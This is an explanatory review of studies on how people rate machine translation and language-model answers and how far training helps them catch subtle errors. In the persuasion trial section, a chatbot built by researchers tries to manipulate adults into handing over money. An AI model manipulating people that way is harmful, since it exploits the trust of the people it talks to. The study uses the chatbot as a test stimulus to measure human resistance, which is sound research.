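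The method mattered more for individual segments, where the two groups of professionals had a Kendall correlation of only about 0.5. If there were no ties, this means they put about three pairs in four in the same order. A simple scale may therefore be enough to find the best system but not to find the sentences that contain errors.

### More agreement, but about what?

Professionals also agreed with each other more when they used MQM. Freitag and colleagues report that the average agreement between two raters was 0.58 for German and 0.41 for English with MQM, compared with 0.30 and 0.17 on the simple scale.

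These figures measure agreement between scores, so they don't show whether raters found the same errors. To make the methods comparable, the researchers sorted MQM scores into seven bands, the first for a score of exactly 0 and the next for scores above 0 and up to 5. A rater who marked only the missing full stop in the leaflet (0.1) would therefore count as agreeing with one who marked only the wrong dose (5). Two raters could also find different major errors and both give a score of 5.

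One of the six professional German raters gave an average accuracy penalty of 0.82 per segment and another gave 1.55, although each rated about the same number of segments from every system. The first marked more style problems, so the two may have put similar faults in different categories. The second may also have noticed more errors or judged them more severely.

Several things besides the list could explain the higher agreement. Different people used the two methods, and the raters who used MQM already had training in it. MQM also cost about three times as much as the simple scale, which suggests that raters spent longer on each segment. No crowdworkers used MQM, so the study can't show whether the list would have helped people without translation experience. The researchers also didn't plant any errors, so nobody knows what share of the mistakes either group caught.

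### Marking less or looking twice

Freitag and colleagues found that counting only major errors ranked the systems in almost the same order as the full score, so comparing systems may require much less detail than MQM collects. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi and colleagues (2024) removed the error types. Raters mark the words that contain a problem, label it minor or major, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. In a test on English-to-German translations, this was faster and cheaper than MQM and about as reliable. The competition adopted the method the same year.

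Riley and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, kept the full list of error types but added a second pass, in which a rater reviewed and edited existing MQM annotations. These could be the rater's own, another person's or a program's. The annotations improved, mostly because raters found errors that the first pass had missed. Trained raters with a detailed list therefore still overlook errors they can recognize on a second look, as Peisakhovsky and colleagues' reviewers did with news summaries.

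### Teaching a taxonomy

The MQM raters were professionals who had experience with the scheme, so Freitag and colleagues kept their instructions short. Raters without that background need more preparation. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) created the Scarecrow taxonomy for crowdworkers to use on news paragraphs written by people and by older models, up to GPT-3. Over several trial rounds, they had 30 crowdworkers mark problems in 60 paragraphs, at first without a fixed list, and used the results to refine ten error types, including bad math, self-contradiction and redundancy.

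Dou and colleagues paid each candidate $40 to take a long qualification task that taught the ten error types and tested candidates on them. Those who scored at least 90 out of 100 could continue and earned $3.50 for each paragraph they annotated. They highlighted each problem, chose its type and severity, and explained it.

Even after this preparation, each worker found only a small share of the problems. In early trials, the researchers noticed that most of the problems workers marked were real but that any one worker was likely to miss a given error, so they had ten people read every paragraph. If each reader has a 20% chance of noticing an error, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten readers notices it is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

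The researchers also compared each worker's marks with the combined marks of the other nine. On average, a worker marked 35% of the words that the others had called redundant, but only 3% of those they had marked as factually wrong. These figures probably underestimate hit rates, because a worker who noticed the same problem but chose another type or highlighted fewer words lost credit, and some of the other nine workers' marks were probably mistaken.

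The low figure for factual errors is still unsurprising, because the taxonomy defined them as facts that the rater *knows* are wrong. One example calls Justin Trudeau the prime minister of Japan. Having a category for factual errors doesn't help a rater who has never heard of Trudeau catch this mistake. Scarecrow also includes a "Needs Google" label for claims that a reader would have to look up, but the label doesn't show whether a claim is true. Workers used it most on text written by people.

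Kamoi and colleagues trained their 14 annotators more intensively. Each received nine pages of instructions with worked examples, then practised on five difficult cases for each of three tasks. The researchers checked their answers and gave detailed feedback. Anyone who made major mistakes received five more cases, and this continued until everyone understood the instructions. The training took about two weeks.

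The instructions explained how to handle cases that annotators might otherwise have judged differently. For example, if a model had to write a math problem and solve it, an unanswerable problem counted as a failure to follow instructions, while a faulty solution counted as a reasoning error. Annotators could answer "not sure", and the researchers removed those cases from the final collection.

### A pass mark is also a filter

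People who pass a qualification test may do well because they learned from taking it or because they were already better than the candidates who failed. Suppose half of all candidates catch 60% of errors and the other half catch 30%, for an average of 45%. If only the first half pass, the average among those accepted is 60%, even if nobody learned anything. Training that improved every candidate by 15 percentage points would produce the same average without rejecting anyone.

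Dou and colleagues combined training with selection by teaching candidates and then applying a pass mark. Kamoi and colleagues repeated the training for people who made mistakes instead of rejecting them, so they relied less on selection at this stage. However, they had started with faculty members and graduate students, who might have done well after reading a single page. Their annotators' high hit rates also came from tasks they had designed to have clear answers.

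Neither study had an untrained comparison group, so neither shows the effect of the teaching alone. To measure that effect, researchers would need to train a randomly chosen subset of raters and test all the raters on the same errors.

### Scientists judging answers about their own papers

A list can help even people who know the subject extremely well. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy of errors with scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center. Two of the scientists asked a model 68 questions about papers they had written and commented on its answers. The researchers used these comments to identify 20 kinds of error in seven categories, including invented information, omissions and failures to combine material from several papers.

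In one of the first answers, the model described how engineers had tested a set of microphones before using it. A specialist in language models noted that the answer lacked detail and left out crucial information. The scientist knew which test was missing, that it was the first one, and that most of the lessons for improving the equipment had come from it. A category for omissions would have prompted both of them to look for missing information, but only the scientist could say what it was.

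Martin-Boyle and colleagues then tried the list with ten other scientists, who had 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each asked 12 questions about three of their own papers. They first read the answers and commented freely, then went through 34 questions based on the list. The table shows how many scientists reported some of the errors at each stage.

| Error | Free reading | With the list |
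|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Right idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citations or citation details | 1 | 8 |

False citations showed by far the largest increase, although its size is uncertain because the paper's text names only five scientists who found them with the list. During free reading, only one scientist deliberately checked the citations, and another happened to notice a mistake in their own name. Checking a paper's authors and title takes no scientific training, and these were the scientists' own papers, so they evidently had the knowledge to catch the errors but hadn't thought to look. The researchers suggest that the scientists didn't know how often models invent citations, or found checking them too much work in a two-hour session.

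All ten scientists used the list when they reread the answers. The study had no group that reread them without it, so it can't rule out that some scientists found the false citations simply by rereading. But rereading alone would probably have turned up more errors of other kinds too. Reports of some kinds rose only slightly because most scientists had already reported the error. However, few had reported invented numerical data or technical terms, and none of the others did so after using the list. This suggests that the list's specific question about citations made a difference.

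The model was Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model from 2023, and newer systems may make fewer of these mistakes. The result is more useful as evidence about the scientists, who concentrated on the science and assumed the references were correct.

### Splitting an answer into small claims

Raters can also work through a list of the claims in an answer. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) used this approach for questions about contracts. A language model splits an answer into small, self-contained claims, and a lawyer labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant. The lawyer can also add important information that the answer left out and label it "missing".

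In one example, someone asks about the payment terms in a contract. The answer correctly says that the terms depend on a separate schedule and that customers must pay invoices within 45 days. It also says that an order form may set different terms, which is labeled irrelevant. It doesn't mention that the supplier can suspend its services if payment is late, which counts as a missing claim. A lawyer giving the whole answer a single score might never record the irrelevant claim or the missing one.

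Enguehard and colleagues had legal experts evaluate 150 answers, first with overall scores on a five-point scale and then claim by claim. Agreement on correctness rose from 0.77 to 0.88. The published figures for each type of contract imply that these are simple shares of answers, so the experts agreed on 115 answers when using overall scores and 132 when judging claim by claim.

The experts' agreement does not show that they found more mistakes. Typically, more than 90% of the answers were fully correct, so the experts could have agreed on most of them while missing the same errors. Because the model made so few errors, the researchers wrote 20 extra answers with deliberate ones, but the agreement figures appear to leave these out.

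The two methods also defined correctness differently. In the claim-based method, the correctness score was the number of correct claims divided by the number of correct and incorrect claims, and omissions counted towards a separate relevance score. With overall scores, one expert might have lowered the correctness score for an omission while another did not. Part of the improvement could therefore come from moving the difficult decision about omissions into the relevance score.

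Agreement on relevance barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.54, which the researchers attribute to how subjective relevance is. This score covered omissions as well as irrelevant claims, so breaking the answer into claims did not help the experts agree on omissions. These are often the hardest errors to notice, and a list of an answer's claims does not show them.

### What a list can hide

A rater who works through a list may stop looking for other errors. When scientists read freely, Martin-Boyle and colleagues found three kinds of error that were not on their original list: invented mathematics, false technical explanations, and false claims about general science or related research. For example, one scientist asked what a diffractive optic is, and the model said that it changes light through processes such as reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. Such a device works by diffraction,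 which the answer did not mention, and the scientist noticed the mistake without a prompt. The scientists might have missed such errors if they had started with the list, but no group used only the list to test this.

Raters can put unexpected errors in an "other" category, but they may rarely use it. In Freitag and colleagues' study, raters used it for only 0.5% of the errors in German translations and 0.1% of those in English ones. The MQM list may be nearly complete, since translators have had years to refine it, but the figures would be the same if raters seldom noticed unlisted problems.

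A list of claims has a similar weakness if a program writes it. When Enguehard and colleagues examined the mistakes in their fully automated version, they found 34 cases in which the model had left part of the answer out of the list. A lawyer who judged only the listed claims would not check the missing part, even if it contained an obvious error.

The scientists also found the 34 questions tiring, and tired raters may answer the last ones carelessly. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest leaving some checks to software, such as whether a cited paper exists, so that experts can concentrate on errors that take expertise to find.

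A list can even raise agreement between raters while reducing the total number of errors they find. Suppose an answer contains 20 errors and each of two raters finds 12. If they search independently, about seven of the errors they find will be the same, and they will find about 17 in total. If both use a list and find the same 12 errors, they will agree perfectly but miss the other eight.

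## How much does training improve the detection of subtle mistakes?

In a fair test of training, researchers choose at random which raters to train and then have everyone judge the same new items. Some items contain known errors and others do not, so researchers can compare false-alarm rates as well as hit rates. The false-alarm rate matters because lessons about language models usually include warnings, and a rater who has just read a warning may object to more answers, whether or not they contain errors.

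The test also needs many raters. If training raises the hit rate from 50% to 60%, researchers need almost 400 judgements of faulty items from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That means about 100 raters per group if each rater sees four faulty items.

### A short lesson about ChatGPT

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, came close to this design, but with only 36 students, all Estonians in their last year of school. They randomly gave each student one of two texts. The control text briefly introduced ChatGPT. The training text also explained how the model predicts the next piece of text, showed screenshots of its mistakes and gave advice on using it wisely. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the training text and 0.9 minutes on the control text.

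Each student then saw eight maths puzzles meant for pupils about four years younger, along with GPT-4o's answer to each. Four answers were right, and the other four looked trustworthy at first but contained errors that a critical reader should have been able to find. Students decided whether to use each answer, and those who rejected one chose from four alternatives.

| | Control group (17) | Trained group (19) |
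|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (hit rate) | 44% | 51% |
| Correct answers rejected (false-alarm rate) | 19% | 37% |
| Right decisions overall | 62% | 57% |

The trained students rejected more wrong answers (hits) and more right answers (false alarms), but only the increase in false alarms was statistically significant. d′ measures how well people tell wrong answers from right ones. It was about 0.7 for the control group (−0.15 − (−0.87)) and 0.4 for the trained group (0.03 − (−0.34)). The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

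In most real work, where errors are less common, the small gain in errors caught would not justify the additional correct answers rejected. In a batch of 200 answers, 20 of them wrong, raters who performed like the control group would reject about 9 wrong answers and 34 correct ones, while raters who performed like the trained group would reject about 10 wrong answers and 66 correct ones.

Many of the rejections probably came from general doubt. After rejecting a wrong answer, students found the right one in 22 of 69 cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four alternatives. A student can notice a faulty step without being able to solve the puzzle, so some of the other rejections may have been well founded. But decision times are also consistent with general doubt. Students who spent longer on the wrong answers tended to reject more of them, and the same was true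 for the correct answers.

With so few students, the true effect on the hit rate could be anything from a fall of 13 percentage points to a rise of 27. Puppart and Aru also excluded five people who had read the training text in under 30 seconds. This probably made the training look better than it was, because it removed careless readers from only one group.

Other short lessons have had better results. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text made people less likely both to accept wrong advice and to reject correct advice. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust a real chatbot differently from the simulated AI systems in earlier experiments. The students in their own study may also have learned little from the training text, since those who read it did not feel significantly better informed about ChatGPT's limitations than those who read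 the control text.

### Learning to recognize machine-written text

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested training on far more people, but on a different task. Their raters read short passages and judged whether a person or a language model had written each one. Noticing a contradiction or a false statement can help with both tasks, but people also write false statements, and a model can write a passage without any.

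The raters were American crowdworkers with an approval rate above 95% and more than 1,000 completed tasks. Each read five passages from one type of text: stories, local news or recipes. Without training, they identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was the newer GPT-3, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The raters' explanations suggest why they did so badly with GPT-3. In a sample of 150, almost half of the reasons were about form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and only a quarter were about content. Many raters also underestimated what a model could write. One read a GPT-3 story about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son, and took that detail as a sign of a human author.

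Clark and colleagues then recruited 1,170 new raters and tried three kinds of training:

- Instructions told raters to look for repetition and factual mistakes, and warned them that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them.
- Worked examples gave raters three practice passages. After each guess, they saw the right answer and a short explanation.
- Paired examples showed each practice passage next to one from the other source with the same opening. Raters guessed which one the model had written, then saw the answer and the explanation.

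| Training | Accuracy: stories | Accuracy: news | Accuracy: recipes | Accuracy: all | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 51% | 50% | 50% | 36% | 35% |
| Instructions | 50% | 56% | 50% | 52% | 39% | 35% |
| Worked examples | 57% | 53% | 56% | 55% | 50% | 39% |
| Paired examples | 56% | 52% | 51% | 53% | 50% | 45% |

A hit is a machine-written passage that the rater identified as machine-written, and a false alarm is a human-written passage that the rater attributed to a machine. Both columns are averages across the three types of text. The false-alarm rates are estimates based on the published share of "human" verdicts, assuming that models wrote half of the passages.

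Only training with worked examples significantly improved overall accuracy, and the improvement was not significant within any single type of text. Most of the improvement came from stories, perhaps because the examples corrected the belief that machines can't write creatively. Instructions helped most with news and not at all with recipes.

Worked examples and paired examples both raised the hit rate from 36% to 50%. But paired examples also raised the false-alarm rate by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 4 for worked examples. Sensitivity (d′) rose from roughly 0 without training to 0.1 with paired examples and 0.3 with worked examples. Most of the apparent benefit of paired examples therefore came from raters being more willing to report errors, whereas worked examples also slightly improved their ability to tell errors from correct output.

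Training changed what raters paid attention to more than it changed their accuracy. After the worked examples, half of the reasons raters gave in a new sample concerned content, twice the earlier share. Raters also became more confident, choosing "definitely" human or machine for 65% of the passages, up from 50%, while their accuracy rose by only five percentage points.

Longer training could still help. The raters had at most three rounds of practice, and Clark and colleagues wanted to keep the task short and cheap. They had planned a fourth kind of training, in which raters would rewrite passages to sound more human, but most of the crowdworkers dropped out and the researchers rejected over half of the work they received. The researchers also did not assign training at random, because the untrained raters came from an earlier round of the study, although both rounds used the same passages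 and entry requirements.

### A workshop two days before the test

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied a longer lesson and a more realistic task. At a French school, 76 students in grades 8 and 9 attended a two-hour workshop and 40 others did not. The workshop covered how language models work and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Students also practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, judging the answer and revising the prompt.

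Two days later, everyone solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which students could use or replace. Half the prompts left out information the model needed, so they tended to produce vague or incomplete answers.

In the study by Clerc and colleagues, workshop students' judgements of the chatbot's answers depended more on whether the prompt had been good or poor than the other group's did. This suggests better judgement, but the difference could come from trusting good answers more, rejecting bad ones more, or both. The study doesn't report what share of the wrong answers each group rejected. The analysis also covers only cases in which students used the suggested prompt. Workshop students had replaced more of the poor prompts, so the two groups were not judging the same set of answers.

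The results for the prompts themselves are clearer. Workshop students rejected 48.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 33.3% in the control group, and slightly more of the good ones (25.6% against 20.8%). Average d′ was 0.53 for workshop students and 0.28 for the control group, but neither this difference nor the difference in their general tendency to accept prompts was statistically significant. The pattern is still more encouraging than in Puppart and Aru's study, because most of the extra rejections were of poor prompts.

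The workshop had a stronger effect on what students did next. After using a poor prompt, workshop students asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for control students. False alarms also harmed workshop students' scores less. Control students scored about 4 points lower out of 20 when they replaced a good prompt than when they kept it, while workshop students scored slightly higher. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop may have helped students more with responding to problems than with spotting them. Final scores averaged 11.4 out of 20 for workshop students and 10.3 for control students.

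Some of these differences may have existed before the workshop. The timetable determined which classes attended, and the researchers did not measure students' science ability beforehand. They also left out 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test.

### Caution about the right things

More suspicion can be useful if people direct it at the riskier cases. Ayre, Taba and colleagues found this selective caution in a randomized trial, reported in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*. They showed Australian adults without a university education either an animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. On a five-point scale, intention to ask higher-risk questions averaged 3.12 in the control group, 2.69 among people who saw the images and 2.42 among those who saw the animation. Neither lesson affected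 people's intention to ask lower-risk questions.

However, people can spot a risky question more easily than a false answer, because the risk is visible in the question. The trial measured what people intended to ask, so it can't show whether they would have noticed an error in the reply.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence of selective caution. The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to watch a video about the history of AI or complete a tutorial that had them play a language model in training. A chatbot then tried to persuade them to donate to charity, hand over money for no particular reason or book a featured hotel. The tutorial lowered the odds of persuasion by 42% overall, but persuasion fell in the honest scenarios as well as the malicious one.

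Among the people who paid, those who had completed the tutorial gave more to the charity than the control group did ($71.81 on average, against $62.54) and less to the chatbot designed only to get their money ($43.18 against $60.82). This could mean they distinguished between the two requests. But the comparison includes only people whom the chatbot had already persuaded, and none of them had to find an error.

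### Trained physicians who received faulty advice

Twenty hours of training did not protect physicians from mistakes in a model's recommendations in a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to use ChatGPT's recommendation for each one. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

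Physicians offered unaltered recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered some faulty ones scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. After adjustment, the differences were 14.0 percentage points for reasoning and 18.3 for first-choice diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

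These averages cover all six cases, but only three had faulty recommendations. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the errors must have reduced the share of correct first-choice diagnoses by about 37 percentage points in the cases they affected.

The trial compared faulty advice with sound advice. It had no untrained group, because its registration, *Trust or Verify?*, required every doctor to complete the course before taking part. Untrained physicians might have lost twice as much accuracy as the trained ones, or no more. To measure the course's effect, the researchers would have needed a comparable group of physicians who received the same faulty advice without taking the course. All 60 physicians in a related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also had AI training, so that trial has the same limitation.

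### Teaching a standard or warning about mistakes

Psychologists have run many more controlled experiments on how people rate one another's work, and have compared two main approaches to training. Rater error training warns people about suspicious patterns in their scores, such as leniency and the halo effect, where a single strong quality raises the scores for everything else. Frame-of-reference training teaches a shared standard. Trainees learn what each score means, study examples of weak, average and strong performance, and often practise on further examples and discuss how the standard applies.

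Suppose raters score a model's answer about a drug from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the answer deserves a 5 for all three. A rater trained to avoid the halo effect might give it 5, 4 and 3 so that the scores look more independent. These scores show less sign of a halo but are less accurate. A rater who has studied examples of complete and incomplete answers has a reason to keep the 5 for completeness.

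Experiments in the 1980s found that rater training can reduce accuracy. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy* (Raczynski, 2014) describes one in which Bernardin and Pence randomly assigned 72 undergraduates to no training, error training, or an early form of frame-of-reference training. The students then rated two instructors on 13 qualities. Those given error training showed less leniency and less of a halo effect, but their ratings agreed significantly less with an independent group's ratings than the untrained students' ratings did.

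In 1984, Pulakos compared frame-of-reference training with error training in 108 undergraduates, who received one, both or neither. Each session lasted 75 minutes. The students then watched five videos of managers dealing with employees, and Pulakos compared their ratings with those of experts. Students with only frame-of-reference training were the most accurate, and those with only error training were the least.

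Warning raters about score patterns such as leniency fails partly because these patterns are poor indicators of accuracy. In *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, which combined ten studies with 1,096 participants, the average correlation between the two was 0.05. Without knowing the right scores, it is hard to tell whether high ratings are lenient or accurately describe good work.

Warnings about AI may have a similar effect. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which participants sorted geometric shapes using AI advice that gradually got worse. Encouraging participants to distrust the advice did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

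Frame-of-reference training has much stronger support. Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 review, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared four kinds of training. Raczynski reports that it covered 29 studies and found that frame-of-reference training had a large positive effect on accuracy. A large effect is conventionally about 0.8 standard deviations, which would make the average trained rater more accurate than about 79% of untrained raters. The improvement from Clark and colleagues' worked examples was 0.25 standard deviations, which would put the average trained rater ahead of about 60% of untrained raters.

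*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the review with more than four times as many studies and again found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy. One of the measures that improved most was differential accuracy, which is how closely a rater's scores for different people rise and fall with the experts' scores. A rater who only became stricter with everyone by the same amount would not improve on this measure, so the benefit of the training can't be only a change in general severity, as the effect of a warning might be.

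Not every experiment found a benefit. In 1979, Borman trained half of 123 raters with warnings, recorded examples and discussion, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Raczynski questions that result because the raters and the experts used different scales.

A larger doubt is whether these findings apply to language models. The people in these experiments could see the performance they were rating, and training taught them how to score it. Training could similarly teach raters of model outputs how serious an omission has to be to count as major. But a rater who doesn't know that a later court has overturned a case won't learn it from examples of how to score legal answers. A shared standard probably helps raters judge the errors they have noticed more than it helps them notice errors.

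### Practice, feedback and lasting effects

Frame-of-reference training usually includes several activities, and some may help more than others. In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) separated the taught content from the practice and used a stricter control group than earlier studies. Repeated practice improved accuracy, and feedback on the practice ratings improved it further. The taught content increased agreement among raters but not their accuracy.

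This result suggests that gains attributed to the shared standard in earlier experiments may have come from practice. It also fits Clark and colleagues' study, in which raters who only read instructions improved by about two percentage points, while those who made three practice judgements and saw the answers improved by about five. However, that study did not isolate the effect of practice.

Combining several kinds of training may be worthwhile. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, found that people who received a combination of four programmes gave task performance ratings closest to those of expert judges. When participants rated "citizenship", meaning helpful behaviour beyond the job itself, the combination improved employees' ratings, but students' ratings did not vary with the type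 of training.

Raters may not need to train as a group. Raczynski randomly assigned 66 experienced essay raters to similar training, either at their own pace or in a class with discussion, and then had them score 50 essays that experts had already scored. The two groups were about equally accurate. Since everyone received training, the study doesn't show how much either group learned.

Most of these experiments tested people soon after training. Puppart and Aru's students started the puzzles within minutes, and Clerc and colleagues waited two days. In an early workplace study from 1975, Latham, Wexley and Pursell trained people to avoid four common rating mistakes by showing them recorded job interviews and having them discuss their ratings. Six months later, the trained raters still made significantly fewer of those mistakes than an untrained group. The researchers did not compare the ratings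 with experts' scores, though, so the training may have had a lasting effect on rating habits but not on accuracy.

Practice with an AI assistant can also teach people to depend on it. An MIT study followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news headlines and images were real or manipulated. According to AInauten's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds*, participants were 21% more likely to judge an item correctly with an AI assistant's help, but by the fourth week their unaided performance on new images had fallen by 15.3%. In its account of the work, MIT Media Lab suggests that systems that guide people's reasoning may be better for learning than systems that supply an answer.

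The order in which raters see feedback may matter. A rater who sees an AI checker's verdict before reading an answer can agree with it without looking for the error. Raters still have to practise finding mistakes if the verdict appears only after they have judged the answer. Clark and colleagues' worked examples used this order, showing the right answers after raters had made their judgements.
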